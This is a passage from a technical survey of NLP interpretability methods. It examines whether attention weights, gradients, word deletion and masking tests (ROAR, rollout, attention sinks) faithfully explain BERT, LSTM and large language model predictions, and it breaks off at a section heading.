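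Sentiment may be an easier case for the method. In *Adapt or Get Left Behind*, Rietzler, Stabinger and colleagues (2019) used input reduction to explain BERT's sentiment predictions about particular features of laptops and restaurants. They note that the method requires the model's confidence to be meaningful on unfamiliar input, and they found most of their reduced sentences interpretable. They never deleted the phrase that named the feature, which kept the task well defined.

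### Shuffled words

Two studies suggest that classifiers often don't react strongly to broken sentences, which makes it harder for experimenters to see when a deletion has taken the text too far. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT and two related transformers, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. They used only examples that the models had classified correctly, with equal numbers from both classes, so random guessing would score 50%. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, ran similar tests on RoBERTa and also deleted the half of the tokens with the lowest gradient-based scores. They measured how often the prediction stayed the same, whether or not it was correct. In the table, the first column of figures comes from Pham and colleagues and the other two from Gupta and colleagues.

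| Dataset and task | Correct predictions kept after shuffling (%) | All predictions kept after shuffling (%) | All predictions kept after deleting half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, grammaticality | 50.7 | – | – |
| RTE, entailment | 75.7 | – | – |
| MNLI, entailment | – | 79.4 | 69.4 |
| SNLI, entailment | – | 81.1 | 72.7 |
| QQP, paraphrase | 83.2 | 88.4 | 80.4 |
| MRPC, paraphrase | 83.9 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
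| SST-2, sentiment | 84.0 | 84.8 | 82.5 |
| QNLI, whether a passage answers a question | 89.4 | – | – |

In Pham and colleagues' tests, the models' confidence fell by only about 2% on the tasks other than CoLA. Gupta and colleagues found average confidence of 92% to 99% on their nonsense inputs, depending on the dataset. One film review in their study describes the film as a by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise. After deletion left little more than "won do to franchise", RoBERTa still classified it as negative with a probability of 99.96%. Crowd workers judged 86% of the half-deleted texts incomprehensible.

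An unchanged prediction is sometimes reasonable. A reader can tell that "thrilling are the performances film" is praise, and Pham and colleagues estimate that the single most important word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of SST-2 sentences. Unchanged predictions are harder to justify on QNLI, where one question asks how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. When Pham and colleagues swapped two nouns to ask how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions, RoBERTa still classified the passage as answering the question, with a score of 0.99.

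Much of this seems to come from matching words between the two texts. RoBERTa has 144 attention heads, 12 in each layer, and each head computes its own set of attention weights. Pham and colleagues found 15 heads that link similar words in the question and the passage. Zeroing these heads lowered accuracy on QNLI from 100% to 75.5%, while zeroing 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%.

The CoLA results show that the models can use word order when the task rewards it. The models classified nearly all the shuffled sentences as unacceptable, and they scored near 50% because half the sentences had been acceptable before shuffling. Pham and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to recognize sentences with two swapped words before training it on each of the other tasks. On RTE, the share of correct predictions that stayed correct after shuffling then fell from 81% to 64%, and accuracy on normal examples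 rose slightly.

They also compared word-importance scores before and after shuffling, using LIME, which masks many random combinations of words and measures the effect on the prediction. On four of the six two-class tasks, the average size of the scores hardly changed. But the comparison used only examples whose predictions had stayed the same through five different shuffles, so stable scores were likely.

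Gupta and colleagues' results also help to identify the kind of overconfidence involved. Three standard calibration methods made RoBERTa's confidence on normal MNLI examples more accurate, but the share of predictions it kept on nonsense fell by at most two percentage points. Training that rewarded uncertainty on nonsense, much like Feng and colleagues' fine-tuning, lowered that share to an average of 35%. With an extra class called "invalid", the model rejected 95% to nearly 100% of the nonsense, although it had trained on similar examples. Training on nonsense therefore largely solves the problem, while general calibration doesn't, as Longpre and colleagues' results with BERT would suggest.

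### Large language models

Unlike most classifiers, a large language model can reply that a question makes no sense, but it may not do so. *AbstentionBench* tested 20 models on questions without a definite answer, including underspecified ones like the Broncos question without the team's name. It found that knowing when not to answer was still an unsolved problem, and that larger models did little better. Some models have improved at a related task, challenging questions that are nonsensical because of their content rather than missing words. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models accepted such questions at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025, while Anthropic's later models challenged more than 70% of them.

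Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, deleted whole classes of words from questions. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, GPT-5.4 answered 90.8% of the full questions correctly. It scored 82.8% without articles, prepositions and similar words, and 41.5% with only nouns, verbs and numbers. The researchers also lowered the answer limit at each stage, from 400 tokens to 300 and then 200, so some of the drop may come from answers that were cut off. Still, deletion by a fixed rule did far more damage here than input reduction does, as we would expect, because a fixed rule does not select harmless deletions. In longer prompts, a search can find plenty to delete. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports removing an average of 65% of the characters from prompts with worked examples while preserving the content of the output.

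Results with scrambled sentences are mixed. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, report that a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?". But when they fine-tuned three sizes of the model OLMo-2 on pairs such as Paris and France, replacing the normal words with random ones lowered accuracy from over 0.9 to between 0.13 and 0.24. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, shuffled the words of models' own written reasoning before asking for the final answer. On competition mathematics, two of three models did about as well as before, and the third fell from 91% to 62%. On programming problems, one model fell from 56% to almost zero. The shuffled mathematical reasoning usually contained the answer, so the model may only have had to find it.

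*Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) found that shuffling the words of the facts supplied with a question had little effect on language models' answers, and suggests that the models may restore the word order internally before they answer. Scrambling does affect models' internal representations. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared these representations in pairs of models and found that scrambling one model's input reduced their similarity from 0.47 to 0.22, while a paraphrase reduced it only to 0.44. The difference was small in the first layer and grew towards the middle of the network. If a model can repair a damaged sentence, it may also infer a deleted word from the words around it, and its answer would then stay the same even if it depended on that word.

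## Whether a drop after deletion reflects lost evidence or ungrammatical text

Both changed and unchanged predictions after a deletion can mislead an experimenter. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a sentiment classifier that treats broken syntax as a sign of a negative review. It rates "It's a masterpiece." as positive. Deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It's a .", which it rates as negative, so the word appears to be the evidence for the positive rating. But deleting "a" also breaks the syntax, and nearly every word in the sentence gets a high leave-one-out score, whether or not it has anything to do with sentiment. A review already rated negative stays negative after any deletion, so even a word like "dreadful" may score close to zero.

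The out-of-distribution objection to deletion tests is that deleting a word both removes evidence and leaves a text unlike those in the training data, so the change in output combines the two effects. Real classifiers seem only partly sensitive to grammar. When Gupta and colleagues shuffled the words of film reviews, RoBERTa's prediction stayed the same for 85% of them and changed for the other 15%, although no words had been removed.

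Harbecke and Alt propose replacing a word instead of deleting it. Their score for a word is

r(xᵢ) = f(x) − Σ p(w | x without xᵢ) · f(x with w in place of xᵢ)

where f is the probability of the class, the sum runs over candidate words w, and p is the probability that a language model gives each candidate in that context. They took the candidates from BERT and compared the results with deletion scores for RoBERTa classifiers. The average Pearson correlation was 0.60 on MNLI, 0.52 on SST-2 and only 0.25 on CoLA, where the model has to judge grammar and a deletion can change the right answer.

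Broken grammar can't account for all of the disagreement between deletion and replacement scores. In the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the word "forced" gets a high score from replacement but not from deletion. BERT's suggested replacements include "warm" and "beautiful", and either one lowers RoBERTa's probability of a negative verdict to below 0.1%. That drop comes from the praise BERT added rather than the criticism it removed, so a replacement that keeps the sentence fluent can still introduce new evidence.

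### Sorting the earlier tests by exposure

The objection applies to some of the experiments on attention much more than to others.

| Test | Text the encoder reads | What may be unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out scores | One word missing | The text, often slightly |
| Deleting words until the decision flips; input reduction | Up to nearly all words missing | The text, often severely |
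| Attention erasure | Complete | The weighted average of the hidden states |
| Attention permutation and adversarial weights | Complete | The weighted average of the hidden states |
| Gradient scores | Complete | Nothing |
| Networks trained with uniform attention, or trained to imitate another network | Complete | Nothing |

The weak correlations between attention and other measures of word importance don't depend on deletion. Jain and Wallace compared attention with leave-one-out scores, which require deleting a word and so breaking the text, and with gradients, which leave the text intact. If broken text had caused the weak correlations, the leave-one-out correlations should be clearly lower than the gradient ones. For the BiLSTM, they are only about 0.03 lower on average, and on SNLI they are slightly higher, even though its texts have 14 words and losing one should do a lot of damage.

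Harbecke and Alt distrust gradients as well. A gradient describes what happens when a word's embedding moves slightly, to a point that corresponds to no word, and they doubt that this reveals much about a model of language. Their objection to what a gradient score means is reasonable, but it doesn't concern ungrammatical text, since the model processes the original sentence.

Attention erasure leaves the sentence intact, but the weighted average that reaches the classifier may be unusual. Serrano and Smith rescale the remaining weights to limit this. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) also interpret Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about detached weights as an out-of-distribution problem, since perhaps no change to the text would lead the model to produce such weights.

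The problem is milder here than with broken text because the classifier after the last attention layer is linear. Its output for any set of weights follows directly from the evidence scores, which the encoder computed from an ordinary sentence. When erasing "dreadful" moves toy model B from 0.085 to 0.512, the new output follows from the other three words' scores. The exception is the long series of erasures Wen and colleagues warned about.

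### Five ways of removing the same words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, measured how much the manner of removal matters. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and SST-2, using ten random seeds for each combination. They then picked 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in each test text at random and removed them in five ways:

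- deleting them outright, which shortens the text;
- putting the placeholder from the models' pretraining in their place;
- setting their embeddings to zero;
- masking attention, so that no layer attends to them, while the other tokens keep their positions;
- filling the gaps with words sampled from a language model and combining the predictions for ten such fillings.

Attention masking is closer to input deletion than to the attention erasure of 2019 because it acts from the first layer, before any other position can copy information from the token.

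Attention masking and the placeholder reduced accuracy the least. For RoBERTa on SST-2, outright deletion was up to 4.72 accuracy points worse than attention masking. For BERT on the same dataset, zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than the placeholder. Sampled words were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although sampling was the only method that aimed at fluent text. The comparison is a little unfair to sampling, because Hase and colleagues used a single random removal per text for it but took a majority vote over ten for the other four methods. Still, we would expect this result if replacements often behave like "beautiful" in the review above.

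Removing the same proportion of random words takes away about the same evidence by any method, so most of these differences must come from what is left in place of the removed words. But the 4.72-point difference does not isolate the effect of ungrammatical text. Attention masking also produces input that the model never saw in training, so the full effect could be larger. Masking preserves the positions of the surviving words and deletion does not, so some of the 4.72 points may reflect that lost information.

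### What a drop means for one fixed model

Hooker and colleagues, who studied image classifiers, argued in 2019 that when performance falls after a removal, nobody can tell whether missing information or unfamiliar input caused it. Hase and colleagues don't accept this for a single trained model. They argue that if the experimenter removes words and the prediction changes, the removal caused the change, and that what would have happened if such texts had been familiar is a question about a differently trained model.

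Hase and colleagues also object to unfamiliar inputs because people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. When a text is unlike anything in that data, the model's output depends more on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the settings that the designer chose. They call the resulting explanations socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that communicate something other than what people expect of them.

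Their example is a BERT model that classifies single words by sentiment. To explain a prediction, an experimenter replaces the word with a placeholder that never appeared in the sentiment data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that models from two training runs both give "dreadful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but one gives the placeholder 0.90 and the other gives it 0.20. The word's importance is then 0.05 in the first model and 0.75 in the second. Both models learned the same thing about "dreadful" from the same data, so the difference in importance is due only to chance.

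I would not generalize far from this example, and neither do Hase and colleagues, who leave the question of how strongly such factors affect explanations to later work.

The argument that a drop reflects ungrammatical text is strongest when most of the text is missing, since a 179-word review without one word is still close to ordinary text. The argument also doesn't settle the narrower question of whether the output depends on the deleted word. If a classifier's verdict on "It's a masterpiece." depends on "a", a high leave-one-out score for "a" is correct, but it would be a mistake to read that score as evidence about sentiment.

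Hase and colleagues propose Counterfactual Training, which makes texts with missing tokens familiar to the model. To every batch they add a copy of each training text with 50% to 95% of its tokens missing, under the same correct label. The model then does best by predicting the probability of each label given the remaining words, so a fall in confidence should reflect lost evidence. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. For BERT on SNLI, it raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on SNLI can fall by only about 50 points before it reaches chance, so much of the ordinary model's drop occurred because it had not learned to use the remaining words, not because evidence was missing. Explanations also scored lower on the retrained models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no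 questions, removing the best words found by random search lowered confidence by 56 points in ordinary models and by 32 in retrained ones. As with any retraining, though, the new scores apply only to the retrained models.

### Masking, retraining and masking again

Madsen and colleagues retrain after every removal, and they apply the test directly to attention. They used the BiLSTM classifiers and eight of the datasets from Jain and Wallace's study. Their procedure, Recursive ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), builds on a method by Hooker and colleagues:

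1. Train a network and rank the words of every text by importance.
2. Replace the top 10% of the words in each text with a placeholder.
3. Train a new network on the masked texts and record its performance.
4. Rank the remaining words with the new network, mask another 10%, and repeat until every word is masked.

They did the same with random words for comparison. Each new network has trained on texts full of placeholders, so unfamiliar input can't explain a drop. The new ranking in step 4 deals with redundant words. For example, once "great" is masked, a good ranking should put "liked" at the top.

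Madsen and colleagues plot performance against the share of masked words. They score each ranking by dividing the area between the curve for random masking and the ranking's curve by the area between the random curve and the level for fully masked texts. A score of 100% means that performance fell to that level at once, 0% means that the ranking did no better than chance, and a negative score means that it did worse. The table gives the BiLSTM's average scores over five random seeds.

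| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| IMDb | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
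| bAbI, three supporting facts | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

Attention beats random masking on all eight datasets, though only barely on anemia, and has the highest average on five. Madsen and colleagues conclude that attention can be faithful, depending on the task and the model. They single out SST as the exception because two of the gradient methods do much better than attention there. Attention has a higher average than the plain gradient on every dataset, but their 95% confidence intervals are clearly separate only on SST, IMDb and SNLI.

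The fourth column matters for the older dispute because input times gradient is a signed relative of the gradient score that Jain and Wallace used to evaluate attention. On SNLI, input times gradient did worse than random masking, so a weak correlation with such a measure is little evidence against attention on that task. The largest drops also tended to come within the first 10% or 20% of masked words, after which the rankings became noisy. This supports the suspicion that Kendall's τ partly measured noise.

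The result is limited because every round trains a new network, so the scores apply to a kind of model on a task rather than to any particular trained model. Deleting a word that is informative about the label will worsen every later network's performance, whether or not the original network relied on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's test of attention weights as guides for another model has the same weakness.

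The masking can also leak the correct label. Madsen and colleagues compute importance for that label, so a method may mask "bad" in negative reviews and leave it in positive ones. Any "bad" that remains then signals a positive review, and performance can rise. They argue that leakage can only make a ranking look less faithful than it is. But signed gradient scores depend on which label is being explained and attention weights don't, so leakage probably hurts the gradient methods more and may account for some of attention's lead.

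SNLI results are also harder to interpret because the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the answer. With every word of the premise masked, the retrained networks still scored 67%, compared with 78% on the full text. In Madsen and colleagues' published equations, the hypothesis can influence the classifier only through the attention weights on the premise. If the networks followed those equations, they were passing information about the hypothesis through their weights over a row of identical placeholders. Bai and colleagues had to add artificial letters to film reviews to produce a similar shortcut.

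Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, later gave up retraining after each removal because it takes a lot of computation, leaks the label and tests a different model from the one of interest. They fine-tune RoBERTa once, masking a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of each batch and leaving the other half intact. They also check statistically whether the masked test texts produce unusual internal activations, which Hase and colleagues had not done, though finding no difference doesn't prove that there is none. Importance measures that rely on masking became consistently more faithful in these models, which suggests that leave-one-out scores are a better standard for comparison when a model has learned to handle gaps.

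### A verdict that depends on the method of removal

A hospital or regulator that wants to audit a model already in use can't retrain it first. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) therefore leave the model unchanged and vary how they remove tokens. They keep the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest and either delete the rest or replace them with tokens from other texts in the same dataset, avoiding those that obviously indicate a label. Like input reduction, this checks whether the top-ranked tokens are enough for the prediction.

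They first compute how much of the prediction the kept words preserve:

NSR = [s(kept words) − s(empty text)] / [s(full text) − s(empty text)]

Here s is the model's score for its prediction, and NSR stands for normalized score retention. The win rate is the share of 50 random token sets of the same size that have a lower NSR than the explanation's set. At 50% the explanation is no better than chance. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence and consider an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%.

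In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. If attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive", and those two words alone score 0.72, they retain 0.22 of the 0.28 difference, for an NSR of 0.79. If that beats 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%. When the other words are replaced instead of deleted, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the score falls to 0.61, NSR to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

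The random sets serve as a comparison because a large drop alone means little. Basu and Chakraborty compared the usual raw scores with win rates in a separate test that removed steps from models' written reasoning. The two measures led to different conclusions in 53 cases, and in 49 of them the raw score was favorable and the win rate was not. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model on SST, the raw score was 0.86 but the win rate was only 20%, so removing random steps usually did more damage.

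The attention experiments used seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets. The table shows win rates in percent for two of them. The e-SNLI dataset consists of SNLI pairs with human explanations.

| Model | e-SNLI, deletion | e-SNLI, replacement | IMDb, deletion | IMDb, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 86.4 | 42.6 | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.2 | 74.0 | 52.5 | 75.3 |
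| Qwen 2.5 | 77.3 | 77.5 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| Mistral | 71.1 | 67.5 | 83.8 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek | 63.7 | 65.5 | 84.6 | 80.5 |
| GPT-2 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 44.0 | 38.3 |
| LFM2 | 66.6 | 65.5 | 50.3 | 49.4 |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention scores very well with deletion but worse than chance with replacement. The gradient scores 83.7% with deletion and 83.4% with replacement, so attention is slightly ahead of it under the first method and 41 points behind under the second. Qwen's attention scores almost the same with either method.

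However, the Llama 3.2 figure is the extreme case. Over all 28 combinations of model and dataset, the median gap between the two methods is about 3 points. Only four gaps exceed 10 points, all for the two Llama models. Attention passes the 55% threshold with both methods in 15 combinations, fails with both in eight, and passes with only one in the other five. The choice of method usually doesn't change whether attention passes, but an experimenter who uses only one method can't know whether their case is an exception.

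Replacement and deletion can both produce ungrammatical text. Neither "Gorgeous a seductive an" (replacement) nor "gorgeous seductive" (deletion) is a sentence. Replacement preserves the length of the text, which may be why it gives higher win rates for most models on long IMDb reviews, where deletion leaves only a fifth of the text. But replacement can also introduce misleading words, as Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge. They recommend reporting both figures and treating the gap as uncertainty, which seems right because the Llama 3.2 result doesn't show which figure to believe.

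A fair comparison also has to remove the same amount of text for each ranking. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that an earlier test removed different amounts because it kept each word with a probability equal to its importance score. On IMDb with a Llama model, it kept an average of 80 words for random scores but only 17 for attention. When the amounts were equal, attention from the last layer was better than random scores at finding words that are enough for the prediction, in both a Llama and a Mistral model. It did about as well as random scores at finding words whose removal changes the prediction. Their test sets embeddings to zero, which was one of the more damaging methods in Hase and colleagues' experiments on BERT, and they concede that the resulting input may still differ from natural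 text.

### What remains of the case against attention

In Serrano and Smith's comparison of rankings, erasing the item with the largest attention weight flipped fewer decisions in every model than erasing the item ranked highest by attention times gradient. Ungrammatical text can't explain the difference, because the text was intact in both cases. Unusual weights can't easily explain it either. Erasing the item with the largest weight disturbs the weights most, so if the disturbance alone flipped decisions, erasing that item should have flipped more of them.

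Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted words from the input, so the objection about ungrammatical text applies to their LSTM results. The text was often badly garbled by the time the network's decision flipped, so the exact number of deletions isn't very reliable. But the gap between attention and the best ranking was about as large with the encoder that processes each word separately as with the LSTM. That encoder has no access to grammar, so ungrammatical text can't explain the gap.

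The broader claim that attention picks out the wrong words has weaker support. When Madsen and colleagues trained networks on the masked texts, attention in a BiLSTM identified words that matter to the task, often as well as the gradient methods or better. This doesn't contradict Serrano and Smith, who ranked hidden states by their effect on one trained model. Madsen and colleagues also didn't test the product of attention and gradient, the ranking that beat attention most consistently when the text was intact.

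## Repeating the tests on transformers and large language models

The LSTM classifiers in the original experiments had one attention weight per word, but a transformer has many. GPT-2, a small language model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so when it predicts the next word it puts 144 weights on every earlier token. Researchers have to combine these weights into one number per word before they can correlate attention with leave-one-out scores or delete words in order of attention, and the result depends partly on how they do this.

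Altering the attention weights also has a different effect in a transformer. Each layer builds its hidden states from those of the layer below, so a change in an early layer affects every layer above it. Permuting BERT's attention harmed even single-text classification. But a residual connection adds each layer's attention output to the vector already at a position, so the earlier information at that position would remain even if an experimenter erased all the attention in one layer.

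### Averaging over heads

According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024), the two most common ways to combine attention heads are to take a word's average weight or its highest weight. The two methods can rank words differently. Suppose one head puts 0.9 on "dreadful" and 0.1 on "the", while three other heads each put 0.02 on "dreadful" and 0.4 on "the". "The" ranks first by average weight (0.325 against 0.24), but "dreadful" ranks first by highest weight (0.9 against 0.4).

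*Learning to Attribute with Attention* gives an example in which the language model Phi-3.5-mini had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a report on a football game. Its answer mentioned distances of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those numbers in the report, while two others, in layers 6 and 25, attended to seemingly unrelated passages. A plain average of attention across heads counts all three equally. The paper's method instead learns a coefficient for each head from the effects of random deletions, and scores a passage by the weighted sum of the heads' attention to it. This worked well even for models where the plain average was quite inaccurate, so the weights contained useful information that averaging had obscured.

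Some attention layers also matter less than others. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed the attention part of eight of Llama-2's 32 layers, and its accuracy on BoolQ fell only from 77.7% to 76.5%. They didn't test attention heatmaps, only how pruning affects LIME and a related method. Still, their result suggests that averaging attention over all layers includes some that contribute little to the answer.

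### Attention rollout

Averaging over heads leaves one table of weights per layer, and the upper tables connect hidden states that already contain information from many words. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced, traces the weights back to the input. For each layer, it mixes the table of averaged weights W with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual connection:

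A = 0.5W + 0.5I

It then multiplies the results from the top layer down to the first, R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁. Each entry of R is the sum of the strengths of all paths from an input word to a final position, where a path's strength is the product of the weights along it.

The three positions in an example two-layer model are "was", "dreadful" and a marker whose final vector goes to the classifier. Each cell lists the weights on the marker, "was" and "dreadful", in that order.

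| Layer and receiving position | Averaged attention, W | With the residual connection, A |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, marker | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Layer 1, "was" | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.55, 0.4 |
| Layer 1, "dreadful" | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 |
| Layer 2, marker | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |

The marker's rollout scores are:

- "dreadful": 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.24
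- "was": 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.20
- marker: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.56

In the last layer, "was" has three times the weight of "dreadful", but rollout gives "dreadful" a slightly higher score. Half of that score (0.12) comes through the position of "was", which received information from "dreadful" in the first layer. Rollout therefore addresses the mixing problem from the LSTM experiments.

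It does so only approximately, because the calculation gives the residual connection exactly half the weight in every layer and ignores both the vectors that the weights multiply and the other computations between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the scores as describing propagation within rollout itself, not exactly how the hidden states change.

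Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that had to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They computed a variant of the leave-one-out score by replacing each word in turn with a placeholder and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer. They also tried attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum possible flow from each word. The table gives the average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences when the calculation stops at each layer.

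| Attention score and comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, placeholder | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout, placeholder | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow, placeholder | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Raw attention, gradient | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
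| Rollout, gradient | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

In the last layer, rollout correlates far better with the placeholder scores than raw attention does. But raw attention in the first layer correlates almost as well as the full rollout, presumably because each vector there still represents its own word. Whether someone testing a single layer would conclude that attention in this model is useful or useless therefore depends on whether they chose layer 1 or layer 3. The advantage of rollout was also small in DistilBERT on film-review sentences, where the last-layer correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

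In current language models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the first tokens can reach the output by more paths than later ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout and flow will favor early tokens unless researchers correct for this. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such models and found that it did poorly on SQuAD, with an average precision of 23.1 compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which alters attention and measures the effect. According to the paper, flow requires too much computation to use on large language models.

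### Heavy weights on tokens that contribute little

Within one head, a token's contribution is its attention weight times a value vector, which the head computes from that token's hidden state. If the first token has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, its contribution has length 0.08. A word with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 1 contributes more (0.1), though a heatmap of the weights would make it look one-eighth as important.

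*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT attends heavily to punctuation and to the separator it places after each text, but the value vectors of these tokens tend to be short. For separators, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. BERT also appears to discount common words by giving them shorter vectors rather than less attention. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight.

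In large language models, the first token often gets most of the attention, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the opening marker in a typical prompt. They explain this using the example of a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. When there is no apostrophe, the head's weights must still sum to 1, so they go to the opening marker, whose value vector is the shortest. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a modified softmax that lets the weights sum to less than 1. This change reduced first-token attention from 65% to 3.3%.

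Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they keep the vectors at different positions from becoming too similar. When they changed one word in Gemma's input, such as "greatest" to "best", the change affected other positions much more if they had removed the opening marker. The model may therefore need the marker even though the marker carries no information about the text's topic.

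However, a sink can still affect the output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the first token's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head and pointed slightly away from them. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that this opposing direction suppresses weak signals from other tokens. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes sinks with vectors of normal length that broadcast information to the whole text. A heavily weighted first token can therefore contribute almost nothing, suppress other signals, or pass on information.

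Sinks can also make attention erasure misleading. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on a sink whose value vector is zero. If an experimenter erases that weight and rescales the others to sum to 1, every other weight becomes five times larger, and so does the head's output. The sink would then look very important, although it contributed nothing to the original output. Without rescaling, the output would not change. Serrano and Smith had good reason to rescale in their classifiers, but in a head like this the result would depend on whether the experimenter rescaled.

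### Attention, gradients and perturbation in one formula

Lopardo and colleagues compared the three approaches mathematically, in a transformer simple enough to analyze. Their model classifies film reviews with a single attention layer. It has several heads, no residual connection, and a linear classifier that receives the output at an opening marker. For one head, the gradient with respect to the embedding of word t is

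αₜ [Wᵥᵀw + (w · vₜ − w · c) Wₖᵀq / √d]

Here αₜ is the word's attention weight, vₜ its value vector, c the weighted average of all the value vectors, and w the classifier's vector. The matrix Wᵥ turns an embedding into a value, and Wₖ turns it into a key, a vector of length d. The head computes attention by comparing keys with the marker's query q. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the word with the attention weights held fixed, which Jain and Wallace measured. The second is the effect of the change in the weights.

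The attention weight multiplies both terms, which guarantees some correlation between attention and gradients, as in Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder. But the expression in brackets also depends on the classifier, and its size and direction can differ from word to word.

For perturbation, they analyzed LIME, with a placeholder in place of the masked words. In long texts without repeated words, the LIME score of word t is approximately

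1.5 (αₜ w · vₜ − αₜ′ w · vₜ′)

where the primes mark the attention weight and value vector that the placeholder would have in the same position. This is the word's attention weight times its evidence score, minus the same product for the placeholder. If w · vₜ is zero, the word has no direct influence on the output however much attention it gets, but the heatmap still highlights it. The formula also shows how LIME depends on the choice of placeholder, since a word scores near zero if the placeholder would contribute the same amount.

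Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insights than attention alone. The algebra supports this for their model, where an attention heatmap leaves out the classifier. They didn't delete the top-ranked words to see which ranking flips decisions soonest. Their result is still relevant to the dispute over LSTMs, because each value vector in their model comes from a single word and its position. Attention weights can therefore be incomplete explanations even when no encoder has mixed the words. This fits Chrysostomou and Aletras's finding that attention also ranked words poorly when the encoder processed each word separately.

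The formulas don't extend to deeper models. Lopardo and colleagues also trained a six-layer classifier and compared LIME scores with average first-layer attention on one negative review. The correlation was −0.42, but it was 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. In this review, attention was high on many of the influential words but didn't show which way they pushed the prediction. One review is too little to show how common this is. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) likewise reports that attention was uninformative about the signed effect of a passage in deletion tests on large language models.

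### Deletion and insertion in Llama and Mistral

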